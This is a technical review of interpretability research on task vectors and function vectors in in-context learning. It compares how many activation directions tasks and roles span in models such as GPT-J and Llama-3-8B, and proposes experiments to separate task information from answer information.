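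The team added this vector to the hidden state and measured accuracy on six tasks:

| What the team added to GPT-J | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average hidden state for the task | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The average hidden state is the closest counterpart to the role vectors of Lu and colleagues, but it hardly helped the model do the task when the prompt contained no examples. This may be partly because Todd's team added the average to the existing state, while Hendel's team replaced the state. Still, a spectrum of average hidden states could describe vectors that are poor at making the model do the task.

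Liu and colleagues also introduced in-context vectors in 2023, which are computed from differences between examples. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) groups them with methods that take the average or the principal direction of the activation differences between pairs of contrasting examples. All the pairs demonstrate the same behaviour, so this principal direction doesn't measure how tasks differ from one another. If the pairs largely agree, it mostly follows their average difference, unless the differences are centred first. Centring removes the average, so the principal direction is then the one along which the pairs disagree most.

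### Spread within a task and spread across tasks

A claim that in-context learning is "low-rank" could refer to the shifts that different sets of examples produce for one task, or to the average shift for each of many tasks. Either group of shifts can have high rank when the other has low rank.

Suppose each of ten tasks moves the hidden state along its own direction, and different examples of a task change only how far it moves. The shifts within each task then have rank one. If the ten directions are at right angles and the average shifts are equally long, the averages span ten dimensions, or nine after centring. The number of directions found therefore depends on whether we measure the shifts within one task or compare the averages across tasks.

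Conversely, the averages of ten tasks could lie along one line while the choice of examples spreads each task's vectors across a hundred directions.

Putting every vector from every task into one matrix mixes the two kinds of spread. With the same number of vectors for each task,

total covariance = covariance of the task averages + average covariance within tasks

Suppose the ten average shifts in the first example have length 1, so their total centred variance is 0.9. If the choice of in-context examples adds another 0.9, spread evenly over a hundred other directions, the participation ratio of the pooled vectors is about 33 instead of 9, and most of those 33 dimensions would reflect the choice of in-context examples.

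Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, with different examples and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and on a two-dimensional map each task formed its own cluster. This is good evidence that the task affects the vectors more than the particular examples do, but it doesn't show how many directions the vectors span, because tight clusters can span few or many.

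More examples also reduce the spread within a task. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested eight tasks with 50 sets of examples each. They subtracted the model's hidden state with no examples from its hidden state with 1, 2, 4 or 10 examples on the same query, so they measured the same kind of prompt-induced shift as the one used for roles. On a plot of the first two principal components, the shifts drew closer together as the number of examples rose, mostly between one example and four. Task vectors from one-example prompts would therefore contain more noise than those from ten-example prompts, and would probably give a higher count of directions.

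### Thirty ways to add a number

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest spectrum across tasks. Its 30 tasks were to add 1, add 2 and so on up to 30. A prompt for "add 7" might contain "12 → 19" and four other examples, followed by a new number.

All 30 tasks use the same input numbers, so the query gives no hint of the task. Most collections of tasks lack this property. For example, "France →" suggests a capital, and a verb suggests a change of tense. The vectors for those tasks therefore also reflect differences in subject matter.

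In Llama-3-8B-instruct, Hu's team found 33 heads, out of 1,024, that together carried most of the task information. They then narrowed these to three, in layers 13 and 15. For each head, they averaged its output for every value of k (the number to add) and ran a principal component analysis on the 30 averages. Six components explained 97% of the variance. Function vectors built from the three heads gave 79% accuracy without examples, and 76% when the team kept only the six components of each head.

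Six components is low for 30 vectors, since an even spread would need 29 to reach 97%. It is still high for tasks that differ only in one number, because the vectors lie on a curve. The team found six directions along which a head's output rises and falls as k increases, in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Together with the waves of periods 5 and 10, it gives the last digit of k, while the two slowest waves give its rough size. This is an observed example of the curve with harmonics described earlier.

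The count applies to the 128-dimensional output of one head, not to the whole residual stream. The three heads have similar periods, which suggests that they follow the same six waves. If so, each output is a linear function of the same six values, and their sum also spans about six dimensions. A more serious limitation is that the tasks are 30 versions of one operation. Thirty unrelated tasks, such as translating words and naming capitals, would presumably need more directions.

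### Do 34 relations need 73 dimensions?

Tang and colleagues report a much higher number for more varied tasks. They tested 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, from CounterFact, a dataset of facts, using 12 examples per prompt and 90 queries per relation. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, they found a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, that they interpret as the space of task concepts.

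This count comes from the cross-covariance between the hidden states and a matrix of targets, which records how each entry of the hidden state varies with each entry of the target. The team kept enough directions to cover 98% of the squared singular values. The count can't be the number of directions among average task vectors, because 34 averages span at most 33 directions after centring. If the targets had identified only the relation, with one column for each, the count could not have exceeded 34, so the targets must have distinguished more than relations. The obvious candidates are the answers themselves, such as Paris and Rome.

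The researchers tested the subspace by running the model on each query twice, once with good examples and once with corrupted ones. They then copied parts of the hidden state from the good run into the corrupted run:

| What the team copied at layer 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| The whole hidden state | 65.5% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |

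The good run reached 66.0%, so the 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy and the rest restored none. However, both runs had the same query, and by layer 30 of 32 the good run's hidden state probably already contains the answer. Copying that state would raise accuracy even if it carried no information about the task. Hendel's dummy query avoids this problem.

The layers at which each intervention worked support this reading. Copying the hidden state had almost no effect before layer 15, and its effect rose steeply after layer 21. Todd's function vectors, which come from other queries and can't contain the answer, worked best in the early and middle layers and lost most of their effect in late ones.

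Tang's team also injected states from a different relation. The model switched to the new relation's answer in 58.8% of cases when they used the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one learned from an unrelated task. The result therefore depends on these particular directions. But a subspace learned from an unrelated task would probably lack the directions for the right answers, so the controls don't show whether the learned subspace represents the task or its answers.

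A researcher could change the query to test whether the 73-dimensional subspace carries the task or the answer. They would record the state for France in a prompt about capitals and inject its component in that subspace into a prompt that ends with "Italy →". The model should answer "Rome" if the subspace carries the task and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

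Counting directions among task vectors assumes that each task has one vector. This assumption fails for some tasks.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector works like a single example, made by combining the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one example with input x and output y leads to this prediction for a query q, up to a constant:

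prediction = y (x · q)

The prediction is a multiple of y for every query, so the matrix that turns queries into predictions has rank one. It can't represent a rule that sends a to b and b to a, which needs rank two. Dong's team predicted that task vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings for this reason, and confirmed the failure in real language models. Injecting several vectors into prompts that already had examples improved performance across a range of tasks.

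"Rank" here describes the mapping from inputs to outputs within one task, so it doesn't limit how many directions a collection of task vectors spans. The simplified model is also incomplete, because one vector is enough for the task of naming capitals, which maps each country to a different city. The language model must already store the capitals, and the vector only has to trigger their recall, which is how Todd and colleagues describe their function vectors.

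Some rules can be inferred only from several examples together. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found no single vector that worked for a categorisation task. Copying the hidden states at all the example answers worked better than copying a single vector, even one averaged over the whole dataset. For a task that uses factual knowledge, the accuracy curves suggested that information at the answer positions merges into one vector in later layers. A researcher who records the hidden state only at the final arrow may therefore get a useful row for one task and a nearly meaningless row for another.

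Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested far more tasks than anyone else here. They built a set of 3,096 tasks with 30 examples each. On a random 1,000 of these, using Llama-3-8B, vectors from layer 15 worked best on average. Those vectors did well at putting sentences into the imperative, for example, but failed at labelling each word with its part of speech.

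To find out why, the team had the model turn descriptions of cars into a fixed format that lists the colour, city and model. They compared one vector, injected at the arrow, with separate vectors taken from the matching positions in an example's output. Over 100 descriptions, these were the average probabilities of the correct next token:

| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Separate vectors |
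|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

A vector from an example about a green car helped the model write "red" for a red one, so the vector seems to carry an instruction to give the colour, not just the colour green. But the comparison between separate vectors and a single vector favours the separate ones, because the team injected each of them immediately before the token it was meant to produce and injected the single vector only once, at the start. Injecting one fixed vector before every token would show how much of the gain comes from having different vectors.

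Even if the task requires six vectors, they may span fewer than six dimensions. The three that introduce the words "color", "city" and "model" might differ only slightly, and the team reports no spectrum for them. But for a task like this, a matrix with one row per task would leave out most of the examples' effect.

### Looking for a counterpart to the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis runs between the average role and the default Assistant. The counterpart for in-context tasks would be the difference between hidden states with and without examples on the same queries, averaged over many tasks. None of these studies reports that difference for a varied set of tasks, so it is an open question whether a general "follow the examples" direction exists.

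In Todd's experiments with GPT-J, adding examples with shuffled answers raised accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%, even though the examples showed no consistent rule. A general response to seeing examples could explain this, but shuffled examples also show what kind of answer to give. English words paired with the wrong French words, for instance, still suggest that the answer should be French. Todd's team found that function vectors often contain information about the possible answers, although this information alone was not enough to reproduce a vector's effect. Because the possible answers differ between tasks, this part of the vectors would not form one direction common to all tasks.

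A more modest possibility is a direction for the output format. Hu's team suspected that many of their 33 heads only make the model answer with a number, so they replaced the outputs of 30 of the heads with averages over all values of k. Accuracy fell only from 85% to 79%, so those heads evidently don't need to carry much information about k. Removing their outputs would show whether the average matters. If it does, the average is a direction that all the addition tasks share and that centring removes, but tasks with word answers might not share it.

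Tikhonov and colleagues had a language model grade answers separately for format and correctness. With task vectors, format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. For example, the model would answer with a category but choose the wrong one. This fits the idea that the vectors carry format information, but the right format is also easier to produce than the right answer. For classification tasks, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports that early layers separate the hidden states and later layers align them with the directions for the possible labels. A direction that these tasks share in a late layer could therefore represent little more than the need to answer with a label.

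Running each task with correct examples, shuffled examples and no examples would help to separate these possibilities. The average difference between the prompts with shuffled examples and those with none would give a direction for the presence and format of examples. The average difference between the prompts with correct examples and those with shuffled ones would give a direction for following a consistent rule. If either average difference were large compared with the differences between tasks, it would be a reasonable counterpart to the Assistant Axis.

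### Can we compare tasks with roles?

Only Hu's result is similar enough to a role count to attempt a comparison. If six components explain 97% of the variance, at most five are needed to reach 70%. The role counts at that threshold were 4, 8 and 19 in the three large models. The number for addition tasks is therefore similar to the numbers for roles in Gemma and Qwen, assuming Hu's team centred the vectors, as is standard in principal component analysis.

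The similarity means very little, because Hu's vectors are outputs of single attention heads in a much smaller model, there are only 30 of them, and the tasks differ in only one number. Tang's 68 to 73 dimensions can't be compared with the role counts, because they come from a different matrix and a 98% threshold. No study appears to have measured roles and in-context tasks in the same model with the same formula.

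A fair comparison would also have to account for the fact that system prompts give instructions, whereas examples leave the model to infer the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that the two sets of vectors rely on partly overlapping sets of attention heads. If role vectors and task vectors spanned different numbers of directions, the cause might be the kind of prompt rather than a difference between roles and tasks.

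Choosing a layer is also harder. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found that the network rotates vectors from early layers towards task-relevant directions and mostly rescales those from later layers. Rotating the vectors towards a common subspace could lower the number of directions measured.

A researcher could start with Tikhonov's 3,096 tasks and average the vectors for each task over many sets of examples at each layer of Llama-3-8B. They could then do the same with written instructions for those tasks and with Lu's 275 roles, always taking the vectors at the final token of the prompt. Random subsets of 275 tasks would match the number of roles. If tasks given as instructions used about as many directions as tasks given as examples, but roles used far fewer, the low counts for roles would reflect something about roles in particular.
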